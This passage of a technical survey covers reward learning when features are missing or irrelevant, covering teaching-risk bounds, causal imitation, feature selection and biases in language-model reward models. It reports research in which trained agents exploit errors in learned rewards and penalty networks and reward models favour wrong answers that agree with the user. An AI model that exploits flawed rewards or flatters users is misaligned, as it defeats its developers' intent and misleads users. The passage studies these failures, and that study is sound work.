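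The 87.9% is more worrying. The simulated patients mostly followed a similar course, so the date could stand in for the state of the tumour. A reward learned from dates alone would favour chemotherapy in the usual months even for a patient whose tumour grew at a different pace.

### Teaching risk

In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) derive a limit on how much reward a learner can lose when it doesn't see all the relevant features and the reward is linear. The true reward is θ·φ(s), with θ scaled to length 1, and the expert, called the teacher, knows it. The learner sees Aφ(s), where A is a matrix that may drop some features or combine several into one. They assume only that the learner uses some algorithm to find a policy whose feature expectations match the teacher's in the features it sees.

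The kernel of A is the set of vectors v with Av = 0. These are the changes in feature expectations that the learner cannot detect. For a learner with only speed, A = (1 0), and the kernel is the smoothness axis. The teaching risk is the largest true reward carried by a unit-length vector in the kernel:

ρ(A) = max θ·v over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

The best v points along the part of θ that lies in the kernel, so the teaching risk equals the length of θ's projection onto the kernel. It is 0 if the learner's features can express the true reward and 1 if they capture none of it. Scaled to length 1, the courier's weights are (0.360, 0.933). The risk is 0.93 for a learner with only speed and 0.36 for a learner with only smoothness. A learner with the single feature "speed plus smoothness" has a risk of 0.40, because its kernel is the direction in which speed rises as smoothness falls.

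Let μ_T and μ_L be the feature expectations of the teacher and the learner. If they match exactly in the learner's view, the difference μ_T − μ_L lies in the kernel, so the two policies' true values differ by at most ρ(A)‖μ_T − μ_L‖. Haug and colleagues' Theorem 1 extends this to approximate matches. If ‖A(μ_T − μ_L)‖ < ε, then

|θ·(μ_T − μ_L)| < ε/σ(A) + ρ(A)·D.

Here D is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies, and σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A changes the length of a vector perpendicular to its kernel.

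The proof splits μ_T − μ_L into a part in the kernel of A and a part perpendicular to it. A maps the kernel part to zero, so A times the perpendicular part is shorter than ε, and the perpendicular part is shorter than ε/σ(A). Since θ has length 1, the perpendicular part changes the reward by less than ε/σ(A). The kernel part has length at most D and changes the reward by at most ρ(A) per unit of length, which gives the second term, ρ(A)D.

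If A is the identity matrix, the risk is zero and the bound is Abbeel and Ng's ε. Otherwise, a closer match reduces the first term of the bound but not the second.

Theorem 2 concerns how the truly optimal policy looks to the learner. For some weight vector of length 1 on the learner's features, that policy falls short of the best-looking policy by at most

D·‖A‖·ρ(A)/√(1 − ρ(A)²),

where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches a vector. No rival can beat the optimal policy in total, so whatever a rival gains on the visible part of the reward it must lose on the hidden part. That loss cannot exceed ρ(A)·D. The other factors come from rewriting the visible part as a reward on Aφ and scaling its weights to length 1. When the risk is small, a good demonstration therefore looks nearly optimal under some reward the learner can express. Above a risk of about 0.71, the bound exceeds ‖A‖·D,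 the most by which any two policies could differ in the learner's view, and so says nothing.

### A world with five cells

Haug and colleagues illustrate the risk with five cells in a row. An agent starts in a random cell and moves left or right at each step. The rewards, before scaling, are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right. Each cell has its own feature, which is 1 when the agent is there and 0 otherwise, so each weight equals its cell's reward. The squared weights add up to 2.5.

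A learner that sees only the middle cell has a risk of 1, since that cell's weight is zero. If it also sees the rightmost cell, the hidden squared weights add up to 1.5, and the risk is √(1.5/2.5) = 0.77. Adding the leftmost cell leaves 0.5 hidden and lowers the risk to √(0.5/2.5) = 0.45.

The optimal policy goes right as fast as possible and then alternates between the last two cells. With γ = 0.9, its value is 6.20. Its mirror image, which goes left and alternates between the first two cells, visits the middle cell equally often and has a value of −6.20. A learner whose only feature is the middle cell cannot distinguish the two policies, so it may learn the worst possible policy from a perfect demonstration.

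A teacher could instead go to the middle cell and alternate between it and the cell on its right. This policy is worth only 2.09, and the only other deterministic policy the learner could confuse it with is its mirror image, worth −2.09. This demonstration is poorer, but it guarantees a better worst case because its mirror image is less bad.

That advantage depends on how the learner chooses between policies that look equal. If it picks one at random, its average value is zero after either demonstration. The maximum entropy method would also get zero from both, because its reward for the middle cell is the same for left and right. *Learner-aware Teaching* (2019) finds a related problem when the learner has its own preferences. Such a learner may end up with a suboptimal policy even if it knows the optimal policy's feature expectations exactly, so the teacher has to adapt the demonstrations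 to the learner.

### Teaching features in grid worlds

Demonstrations alone cannot lower the teaching risk, but a teacher can lower it by giving the learner a new feature. The teacher might point out a neglected quantity to a person or fit a sensor to a car. The new feature adds a row to A, which can shrink the kernel but never enlarge it, so the risk never rises. Teaching the true reward as a feature would bring the risk to zero, but Haug and colleagues rule this out by limiting the teacher to a fixed list of features. In each round, their greedy algorithm adds the feature that lowers the risk most, and the learner then fits a new policy to the demonstrations.

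They first tested whether the risk is related to performance. The environment was a 20-by-20 grid divided into 100 blocks, with one feature per block and random reward weights. For each number of visible features from 1 to 100, they drew five random matrices A and trained a learner with Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm. They scored each policy from 0 (the worst possible value) to 1 (the best).

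Performance varied less from learner to learner as the risk fell. Many learners with a fairly high risk also did well, and Haug and colleagues conclude that Theorem 1 is too pessimistic in general. High risk mattered less when the discount factor was close to 1. With heavy discounting, an agent must know where the good cells are so that it can reach them quickly, while with little discounting it can do well by heading for any good cell it knows of, even a distant one.

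The risk falls slowly in this kind of test as more features become visible. If the rows of A point in random directions, the average squared risk with ℓ visible features is 1 − ℓ/100. A learner with 80 of the 100 features still has a risk of about 0.45, and it needs 99 to reach about 0.1.

A second test used a 10-by-10 grid with 25 features, a few very good blocks and a few obstacles. In 100 runs, the greedy algorithm usually taught a very good block or an obstacle first. This result mainly confirms that the algorithm works as designed, because hiding a feature with a large weight raises the risk most.

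The third test compared ways of choosing from 70 teachable features, again over 100 runs on the larger grid. Choosing greedily by risk clearly outperformed choosing at random. Choosing the feature that most improved the learner's actual performance did slightly better still, but it took far longer because the teacher had to simulate a round of training for every candidate. This method also requires the teacher to know the learner's algorithm, whereas choosing greedily by risk requires only the true weights and the kernel of A.

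A greedy rule can miss features that are useful only in pairs. Suppose the reward depends on smoothness alone, and one sensor reports smoothness plus ten times the temperature. If a learner has no features yet, adding this sensor lowers its risk only from 1 to 0.995, and adding a thermometer doesn't lower it at all. Together, the two determine smoothness exactly. If a third sensor reports smoothness plus an equal amount of something irrelevant, the greedy rule picks it first, because it lowers the risk to 0.71. A second greedy choice then leaves the risk at about 0.7, while the first sensor and the thermometer would have brought it to zero.

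### How far to rely on teaching risk

Theorem 1 guarantees little when the risk ρ(A) is substantial. Because θ has length 1, the best and worst policies differ in value by at most D, so the term ρ(A)·D allows a loss of at least ρ(A) times the whole range of values. On Haug and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1, the theorem therefore cannot guarantee a learner of an optimal policy a score above 1 − ρ(A). In the five-cell world, the true worst case can be far better than this bound.

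| Cells the learner sees | Teaching risk | Largest loss after matching an optimal demonstration, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | 1 | 12.41 |
| Middle and rightmost | 0.77 | 0 |
| Middle, rightmost and leftmost | 0.45 | 0 |

The second row has no loss because only the optimal policy visits the rightmost cell as often as the teacher does. Any learner that matches the teacher's visits to that cell must therefore follow the optimal policy, even though the other three cells are hidden from the learner.

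The theorem does not account for this because it allows the hidden features to change in any direction, whether or not a policy could produce the change. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges a similar weakness in its worst-case bound, which relies on an adversarial reward that may be very unlikely given the demonstrations. In Haug and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, the reward is fixed and the adversary chooses the learner's policy. In an experiment in *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower*, fixing three weights at 1 instead of their true values of 8, 3 and 8 made almost no difference, because these features varied so little that the algorithm was already suppressing them.

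The risk also depends on the units of the true features, much as Neu and Szepesvári found for Abbeel and Ng's guarantee. Suppose the courier can choose among all four routes, A at (1, 1), B at (0, 0), C at (1, 0) and D at (0, 1), and speed is the learner's only feature. If the learner matches the courier's speed exactly, it can lose at most one unit of smoothness, worth 1 in the courier's reward. The table shows how rescaling smoothness changes the risk and the bound. The bound is in the courier's original reward units.

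| Smoothness multiplied by | Teaching risk | Theorem 1's bound on the loss | Largest true loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 10.05 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.933 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.251 | 1.00 | 1 |

A low teaching risk therefore does not by itself guarantee a small loss. In the bottom row the risk looks modest because smoothness has a small weight, but its range is ten times as large. For a finite decision process, a teacher can avoid both the looseness of the bound and its dependence on units by calculating the largest loss directly, using linear programming to find the policy with the lowest true value among all those that match the demonstration on the features the learner sees.

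Both calculations require the true weights. A teacher may know them, but someone running inverse reinforcement learning does not, because those weights are what they are trying to infer. They can still assume a weight for a missing feature and calculate the resulting risk. For example, if smoothness mattered as much as speed, a learner with only the speed feature would have a risk of 0.71.

Proposition 1 in the same paper makes the stronger claim that whenever the risk is above zero, the truly optimal policy looks suboptimal under every reward the learner can express. This claim fails in finite decision processes. The proof assumes that the set of achievable feature expectations has an interior and a smooth boundary, but in a finite decision process this set is a polytope, with flat faces and corners, and a policy at a corner can be optimal for many different rewards. The five-cell world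 is a counterexample. A learner that sees the middle and rightmost cells has a risk of 0.77, yet it can express a reward that makes the truly optimal policy optimal, namely 1 for the rightmost cell. A demonstration can therefore look optimal even when the learner lacks features it needs.

### Variables that the expert used and the learner cannot see

Haug and colleagues' learner lacks reward features, but its policy can still respond to the full state. A learner that also lacks information the expert acted on may do badly even if it knows the reward function. In causal inference, an unobserved confounder is a variable that is missing from the data and affects both the action and the outcome.

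*Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from highway driving. A drone films the traffic but doesn't record car horns or wind. A horn and wind are each present half the time, independently. The one recorded variable, which stands for the positions and speeds of nearby cars, is 1 when exactly one of them is present. The driver receives a reward of 1 for accelerating when a horn sounds and for not accelerating when none does, and always acts this way.

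Every recorded combination of traffic and action then has a reward of 1. The data fit a constant reward, under which all policies are equally good, and the standard method returns a policy that earns 0.5. Knowing the right reward would not help, because the recorded variable alone contains no information about the horn, so any policy based on it earns 0.5. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a version in which the hidden variable is the braking of the car in front, and the learner again earns half as much as the expert.

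Some hidden variables do not prevent imitation. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for imitation to be possible, based on a diagram of which variables influence which. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the approach to sequences of decisions. Copying the expert works if the recorded variables block every "backdoor" path, meaning every route that links the action and the reward other than through the action's effects. For example, the learner could do without data on a horn if the horn influenced the driver only through the recorded traffic.

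Ruan and colleagues extend this to inverse reinforcement learning, which can improve on a poor expert where copying cannot. Their condition requires a set of recorded variables that blocks the backdoor paths and contains no unnecessary variables. In one of their two-step examples, a learner that uses both recorded variables can copy the expert but cannot calculate the value of a new policy. It can calculate that value if it drops the first variable. An extra recorded variable can therefore prevent the learner from evaluating new policies, whereas extra features never raise the teaching risk.

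In the tests, the causal version matched or outperformed the expert, while standard inverse reinforcement learning did worse than the expert. One test used speeds and accelerations from real highway traffic, though with an invented reward. The method also needs a correct causal diagram, and a user who has not thought of horns will leave them out of it.

Without such a diagram, there may be no guarantee. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues prove this in *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes* for hidden variables that affect the action, the reward and the next state together. For any demonstrations, there is an environment consistent with them in which every policy available to the learner performs worse than the expert's.

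A single decision with rewards between 0 and 1 illustrates the reasoning. Suppose a doctor gives treatment X to 80% of patients who look alike in the records and treatment Y to the rest, and both groups have an average outcome of 0.9. Nobody knows how the Y patients would have done on X. Giving everyone X yields 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 if those patients would all have scored 0 on it, and 0.92 if they would all have scored 1. Similarly, giving everyone Y yields between 0.18 and 0.98. The learner can therefore be sure of at most 0.72, compared with the doctor's 0.9. The theorem shows only that imitation could fail, given what is in the records.

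If the hidden variables affect only the reward or only the next state, the same kind of bounds can make it possible to guarantee that a policy does at least as well as the expert. For each case, the paper gives an algorithm that searches for a policy that meets this standard in the worst environment consistent with the data. The guarantee holds when the search succeeds. Both algorithms outperformed standard imitation, one in a driving task and the other on intensive-care records.

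Later methods use other sources of information. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) separates variables that only the expert sees from noise that nobody sees. It uses the history of each trajectory to correct for the noise and proves an upper bound on the gap between learner and expert. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) combines the backdoor approach with newer inverse reinforcement learning objectives for long tasks. Its two algorithms substantially outperformed earlier causal methods and sometimes the expert, whereas methods that ignored the hidden variables learned nothing useful. All these methods aim for a policy as good as the expert's, and none would let a learner without a smoothness feature work out how much the courier cares about smooth streets.

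## Removing irrelevant features

A designer might include every quantity they can measure, because a missing feature distorts the weights on the others. Extra features never raise the teaching risk and can only enlarge the span, but a larger span also contains more wrong rewards that fit the demonstrations.

Suppose the designer gives the courier's learner a third feature that the courier ignores, the total length of the street names along the route, in units of ten letters. Route A scores one unit higher than route B on this feature, as it does on speed and smoothness. The trips therefore determine only the sum of the three weights, which is 1.386. The shortest weight vector with that sum gives each feature 0.462, so a third of the total weight goes to the irrelevant feature.

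The learner still predicts that the courier takes A on 80% of days. If the courier then had to choose between G and H, where G is one unit faster and one unit smoother but three units lower on name length, it would again choose G 80% of the time. But the learned difference in reward is 0.462 × (1 + 1 − 3) = −0.462, so the learner predicts that the courier chooses G 39% of the time.

### Noise, correlation and optimisation

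An irrelevant feature can gain weight through sampling noise alone. Suppose each trip offers two routes, one of which is better by one unit on both speed and smoothness. The better route's names are one unit longer on half the trips and one unit shorter on the other half. With unlimited data, the estimated weight on name length would be zero. With n trips, its standard error is about 2.5/√n, or 0.25 for 100 trips. An error of 0.25 would change the predicted probability of choosing G over H from 80% to 65% or 89%, depending on the error's sign.

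The errors add up as the list of features grows. With 100 trips and 20 irrelevant features of this kind, the typical combined error is about 1.1 when the options differ by one unit in each feature. This is nearly as large as the real difference in reward of 1.386. With 10,000 trips, the error falls to about 0.11.

More trips do not help separate features that always move together, as in the choice between A and B. If the designer had added eight irrelevant features that all differed by one unit, the shortest weight vector would put 80% of the weight on them. When the correlation is high but imperfect, more trips help only slowly. At a correlation of 0.95, estimating a weight to a given precision takes about ten times as many trips as it would with uncorrelated features. To separate features that always move together, someone must collect trips on which they differ or specify which one matters.

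An optimiser can then turn a small spurious weight into a large mistake. A weight of 0.05 on name length hardly affects a choice between routes whose name lengths differ by one unit, but an agent that searches the whole city for the highest learned reward may find a long detour that scores 30 units higher. The extra 1.5 in learned reward outweighs the penalty for being as slow and rough as B. The demonstrations contain no such detour, so testing on held-out trips would not reveal the problem.

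### Penalties that set weights to zero

An L1 penalty can remove features that gain weight only through sampling noise. By the best-fit conditions given earlier, it sets a feature's weight to zero when the mismatch in that feature's expectation is within a tolerance ε. In the example with 100 trips and unrelated name lengths, the sampling error in the mismatch has a standard deviation of about 0.04, so a tolerance of 0.08 gives name length a weight of exactly zero about 95% of the time.

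The same tolerance also shrinks the weights on the relevant features. It lowers the predicted share of trips on the better route from 80% to 72% and the sum of the speed and smoothness weights from 1.386 to 0.944. With 1,000 irrelevant features, the tolerance must be about 0.16 to usually exclude them all, which lowers the predicted share to 64%. A common remedy is to use the penalty only to choose features, then refit the weights of the chosen features without it.

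When several features vary together, an L1 penalty can select the wrong one. It puts the weight on whichever feature differs most between A and B, as happened when rescaling smoothness gave speed a weight of zero. If A's street names were 1.1 units longer than B's instead of 1, the learner would return a short, readable reward that depended only on name length.

### Selecting features from the demonstrations

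A designer can also choose features before fitting any weights. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) starts from every state variable and every product of two state variables, including squares. A state with d variables gives d + d(d + 1)/2 candidates, which is 14 for CartPole, a task with four state variables in which a moving cart balances a pole. A policy that matches the expert's expected value of every candidate also matches the means and covariances of the expert's states.

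The method then ranks the candidates in three steps.

1. Estimate how densely the expert's states fill each region of the state space, by placing a small Gaussian bump on every recorded state and averaging the bumps.
2. Give each expert trajectory a log-probability by adding up the log-densities of its states.
3. For each candidate, calculate the correlation r between its sum along a trajectory and the trajectory's log-probability. Rank the candidates by the F-statistic, r²(N − 2)/(1 − r²), where N is the number of trajectories, and keep the highest.

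The third step relies on the maximum entropy model, in which a trajectory's log-probability equals its reward minus a constant. A feature that helps predict the log-probability should therefore belong in the reward. Rescaling a candidate feature does not change its rank, because correlations do not depend on units. The maximum entropy method then fits the weights of the selected features.

Baimukashev and colleagues tested the resulting policies on three standard control tasks. The table shows the average true reward over ten test episodes. The benchmark is an agent trained directly on the true reward.

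| Features | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | −468 | 8 | −500 |
| Random selection | −847 | 8 | −500 |
| Hand-picked | −214 | 93 | −500 |
| All candidates | −221 | 115 | −132 |
| Selected by the method | −217 | 455 | −135 |
| Benchmark | −157 | 500 | −74 |

Only the CartPole results support the claim that removing features improves reward. On Pendulum and Acrobot, using every candidate feature earned about as much reward as using only the selected ones, but the selected features led to a distribution of states considerably closer to the expert's. The table gives no spread for the learned policies, so it is hard to tell how much of the CartPole gap would remain in a second training run.

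CartPole is also an odd test of relevance, because its true reward is 1 for every step the pole stays up and none of the 14 candidate features is a constant. The selected features must therefore be proxies that happen to encourage balancing.

#### The probability of a trajectory

The second step of the ranking treats the states of a trajectory as independent, although in a decision process each state depends on the one before. Suppose half the streets are paved and half are cobbled, and the next street is the same type 90% of the time. A route along four paved streets has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9³ = 0.36, and a four-street route that alternates between paved and cobbled has one of 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.0005. Multiplying the separate state probabilities gives 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 for both, so the ranking would not reflect the 729-fold difference in how often the courier drives these routes.

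The method has other weaknesses because it uses only expert trajectories and tests each candidate feature separately. If the expert never collides, the collision feature never varies, so its correlation is undefined. If trajectories differ in length, the log-probability and most feature sums both change with length, which creates correlations unrelated to preference. A distractor that is perfectly correlated with a relevant feature gets the same F-statistic as that feature.

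The follow-up by Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues (2024), *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*, instead multiplies the probability of the first state by the probability of each later state given the previous one. It estimates these probabilities from the density of pairs of consecutive states. This corrects the error in the paved-street example but makes estimation harder, because a robot with 17 state variables needs a density in 34 dimensions, here estimated from 150 trajectories. If transitions are random, a trajectory's probability still depends on the environment's randomness as well as the expert's preferences.

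The follow-up adds products of three variables to the candidate features, which gives 1,139 candidates for a state with 17 variables. It also adds some poor trajectories with low, made-up log-probabilities, so that the ranking isn't based only on the expert's successes. These trajectories came from a briefly trained agent, presumably trained on the true reward, which a real user would not have.

On simulated walking robots, the selected features clearly outperformed the plain state variables and hand-made features in two of four tasks. For the two-legged Walker2d, the average score was 3,108 with selected features, 1,157 with state variables and 1,233 with hand-made features, while the expert scored 4,242. Results were similar for the one-legged Hopper. The gain was smaller for HalfCheetah, and for the four-legged Ant it was well within the spread of the results. Baimukashev and colleagues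 did not test a learner that used all the candidate features, so the experiment does not show whether the gains came from removing features or from starting with richer candidates.

Because the reward is small, a user can read and edit it. The HalfCheetah reward has 12 coefficients. Doubling the part that rewards forward velocity raised the average speed from 0.12 to 0.17, and halving it lowered the speed to 0.09.

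### High test accuracy and failed policies

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, by Jeremy Tien and colleagues, is the most detailed study of irrelevant features. It uses comparisons instead of demonstrations. A simulated judge compares two trajectories by their true reward. A neural network then learns a reward that gives the preferred trajectory the higher total, using the same logistic form as the courier's choice of route. An agent then trains on the learned reward for a million steps.

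Tien and colleagues generated the trajectories with a trained agent that they made act at random anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time. The largest data set had 52,326 comparisons. The learner could observe everything the true reward depended on, along with distractors. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must touch a target. In the other two tasks, a robot feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on a person's arm.

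| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In every task, the failed policy scored higher under the learned reward than the policy trained on the true reward did (45.0 against 3.4 in Reacher). These failures therefore came from a wrong learned reward rather than from weak optimisation.

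The Reacher agent folded its arm and spun because the learned reward gave velocity a small positive weight. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the torque applied, but the network's inputs also included joint angles, the target's coordinates and the joints' angular velocities. Fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data. Spinning can raise velocity far above anything in the training comparisons, so even a small weight can add a lot to the learned reward.

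Removing all the distractors from Reacher greatly improved the policy. Performance fell almost linearly as more of them were left in. Test accuracy improved only slightly when all the distractors were removed, so a user who relied on it would have seen little reason to remove them.

Reacher's success rate remained low even with more comparisons. It was 4% with 780 comparisons, 5% with 7,140 and 10% with 52,326. The feeding task's success rate rose from 6% to 44% and then 60%. The 52,326 comparisons are less varied than their number suggests, because they are all pairs drawn from the same 324 trajectories.

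#### Where removing distractors was not enough

Removing distractors did not help in the feeding task, because the main error there involved a relevant feature. Most trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth predicted reward almost as well as the distance between them did. The network learned the signed difference, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

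Itch scratching failed even with no distractors, more data, a larger network and perfect labels. Performance improved greatly only when Tien and colleagues added a feature recording whether a scratch had occurred, a case of feature construction. HalfCheetah was an exception to the general pattern. Its true reward depends almost entirely on forward velocity, which the network could observe directly, and the learned reward was roughly right with the two larger data sets. The resulting policies were still poor, mostly because the agent failed to optimise that reward.

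Errors by the judge made distractors more harmful. When the judge followed the Boltzmann model, it mislabelled fewer than 3% of the pairs. Test accuracy stayed high, but the policies became much worse, and worse still with distractors. One model with 99.5% validation accuracy produced a worse policy than another with 98.5%. Larger networks did not reliably help. A larger network's reward had a smaller measured distance from the true reward on the training data but a larger one on the states that the trained agent visited.

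Tien and colleagues tried penalizing the agent for leaving the training data, using a second network to estimate how far it had strayed. The agent exploited the errors in that network too, and performance fell further.

#### When the learner cannot see the food

In another experiment on the feeding task, the learned policy succeeded 97% of the time when the reward network could observe the food, but only 4% when it could not. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food. The learner therefore needed this information to infer the reward, even though the policy did not need it to perform the task.

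Without the food in its input, the network put more weight on the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which is relevant, but also on a joint angle and two components of the robot's action, which are irrelevant. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. The 97% is well above the 60% in the main test, although the learner's input included the food in both, so the set-ups must have differed in some other way. The drop to 4% is too large for this difference to change the conclusion.

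#### How much carries over to demonstrations

The same correlations can mislead a learner that uses demonstrations, but some methods partly guard against this. The maximum entropy method, for example, matches the policy's feature expectations to the expert's. If its reward made the arm spin, the policy's angular velocity would be far above the expert's, and the next update would lower the weight on velocity. The comparison learner did not test its reward against a policy in this way.

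The safeguard works only for behaviour possible in the training environment, so it would not prevent the courier's learner from making its error about G and H.

### Using language to identify what matters

When features move together in the data, the learner needs information from elsewhere. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, get it from instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop". They give the instruction and a description of the robot's state to GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, which marks each part of the state as relevant or irrelevant. The reward network then trains on demonstrations with an additional loss. For each irrelevant part j, the loss adds random noise to that part and penalizes the change in reward:

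|r(s with noise in part j) − r(s)|.

With a linear reward, noise of size u in feature j changes the reward by θⱼu. The average loss is therefore proportional to |θⱼ|, so it is an L1 penalty on only the features marked irrelevant. In the courier's case, penalizing name length alone moves all of that feature's weight to speed and smoothness without changing the fit to the trips, and the prediction for G over H returns to 80%. As with other penalties, the penalty's strength depends on the units of each feature.

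The test task was to hand over a mug near a person, a laptop and a table, and the state was described by 19 numbers. A network that received the instruction but no mask needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well as one that also had a mask. Setting the irrelevant parts of the state to zero worked well with correct masks but badly with masks from the language model. The learner cannot use a part that was wrongly set to zero, whereas strong evidence in the demonstrations can outweigh a penalty on using it.

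For clear instructions, the language model identified every relevant part, but about a fifth of the parts it marked as relevant were not. For vague instructions such as "Stay away", nearly half were not. That share fell to about 30% when a newer model, GPT-5, clarified the instruction by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path. These figures come from six simple preferences, each about a single object. In a test on a real robot, Hwang and colleagues found that the language model's masks reduced the average loss in true reward by 45%, compared with 59% for perfect masks.

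A feature may also look irrelevant because the demonstrator did not attend to it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each feature its own rationality parameter βᵢ, so that a trajectory's probability is proportional to exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ). The demonstrations reveal only the product βᵢθᵢ. If it is near zero, the person may not care about the feature (θᵢ = 0) or may have been too busy to show that they do (βᵢ = 0). A sparsity penalty would remove the feature in both cases.

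Merker and colleagues first ask GPT-5.2 which features a typical person would consider necessary. In a simulation with eight features, this filter removed four distractors: the distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. They then look for remaining features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them, and ask the person to attend to those features in new demonstrations. In a study with 12 people, naming the neglected feature improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, while asking for more demonstrations without guidance lowered it by 0.018. The researchers always named the right feature, so the study did not test the detection step. The filter also relies on what most people want, so it would wrongly remove the distance to the apple for someone who cared about it.

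People can instead give a reason for each judgement. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a reward on comparisons in which a robot should pick up the larger of two cubes, and the larger cube was always red. Accuracy was 98% on similar comparisons and 54% after they swapped the colours. With camera images as input, accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, so the learned reward usually ranked the cubes by colour.

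Their method represents the stated reason, "the cube is larger", as a direction in the network's internal space. It trains the network to predict the preference from only the part of the trajectory's representation that lies along this direction. With a second task in which the larger cube was blue, accuracy after the swap rose to 82%, compared with 60% for the same two tasks without reasons. Accuracy was still 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons. Increasing the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task barely helped methods that did not restrict the representation in this way. In a set of four tasks, however, accuracy on pulling the larger cube was lower with reasons (86%) than without (91%). The experiments generated the reasons automatically, and people may give vague or mistaken ones.

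### Length and style in language-model reward models

Developers of language models use a similar process at a much larger scale. They use people's comparisons of responses to train a reward model, a network that scores responses, and then train the language model to earn high scores. The reward model takes text as input instead of a list of features, but it can still learn to rely on irrelevant properties of a response. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures five of them, including length, the number of paragraphs and the number of exclamation marks.

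Such properties also predict the labels in test data. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench2, a standard test for reward models, for surface features that distinguish preferred from rejected responses. In one of the test's six parts, nine of the ten strongest predictors were features such as length and formatting. A reward model could therefore gain accuracy on that part without judging the content. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that many reward models score close to chance on the hard setting of another test, RM-Bench, which controls for style.

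*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics. It compared an incorrect answer of about 184 words with correct answers of about 171 and 477 words. An older model often scored the long correct answer above the incorrect one, but did no better than chance when the answers had similar lengths. Training on data meant to remove this preference for length made several newer models penalise length instead, and they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

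Their correction removes the direction in the network's internal activity that separates long from short answers. In the older model, this lowered the correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07. Across the five models, average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) makes the separation during training and also reports less sensitivity to length.

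Agreement with the user was harder to remove. On questions they otherwise scored correctly, the five reward models scored a wrong answer suggested by the user above the right one in 24% to 63% of cases. Fein and colleagues could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other harm. Agreement is irrelevant in some conversations and informative in others, so no single weight on it is right for both.

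Removing one irrelevant property can also increase reliance on another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty on long responses. The average response fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. A likely reason the penalty raised confidence is that expressing doubt takes extra words, and reward models already tend to score confident answers more highly.

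They also prove that no score on a fixed set of responses can show whether such a correction has succeeded, overshot or moved the problem to another feature, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every response. In the proof, they keep the test set, the true reward and both versions of the reward model the same and change only the language model that training starts from. Different starting models lead to different outcomes, although every score on the test set is identical.

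The evaluator therefore has to examine the trained model's responses. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring correctness, length, confidence and agreement with the user, starting from at least two different language models. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to certify success. Even this check covers only the features the evaluator measures, and the language model may have moved towards a different one.

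## Detecting that the feature set is inadequate

A user can find an irrelevant feature by going through the feature list, but has to infer a missing one from how poorly the listed features explain the demonstrations. A poor fit may also come from a careless demonstrator or too few demonstrations.

In the earlier example, the learner's only feature is speed, but the courier's true weights are 0.386 on speed and 1 on smoothness. If half the recorded choices are between A and B and half between C and D, the courier takes the faster route on 58% of trips. A courier who cared only about speed but chose carelessly could produce the same share and the same fitted weight.

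The careless courier takes the faster route 58% of the time in both pairs. The courier who also cares about smoothness takes it 80% of the time between A and B, but 35% of the time between C and D. A user can see this difference by splitting the log by pair, even though the learner's feature is identical in both. Statisticians call this kind of check model criticism. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (2019) describes it as asking whether a given model could have generated the data, without comparing it to a second model. The expected gap of 45 percentage points is only about two standard errors with ten choices from each pair, but about four and a half with 50 from each.

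Collecting more demonstrations also helps to rule out a shortage of data as the cause of a poor fit. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) split the error of a learned reward into two parts. The first is sampling error, which shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations. The second comes from a wrong assumption about how reliably the expert acts, and more demonstrations of the same kind don't reduce it. They don't reduce the error from a missing feature either. If the fit stops improving as demonstrations are added, the cause is probably not a lack of data.

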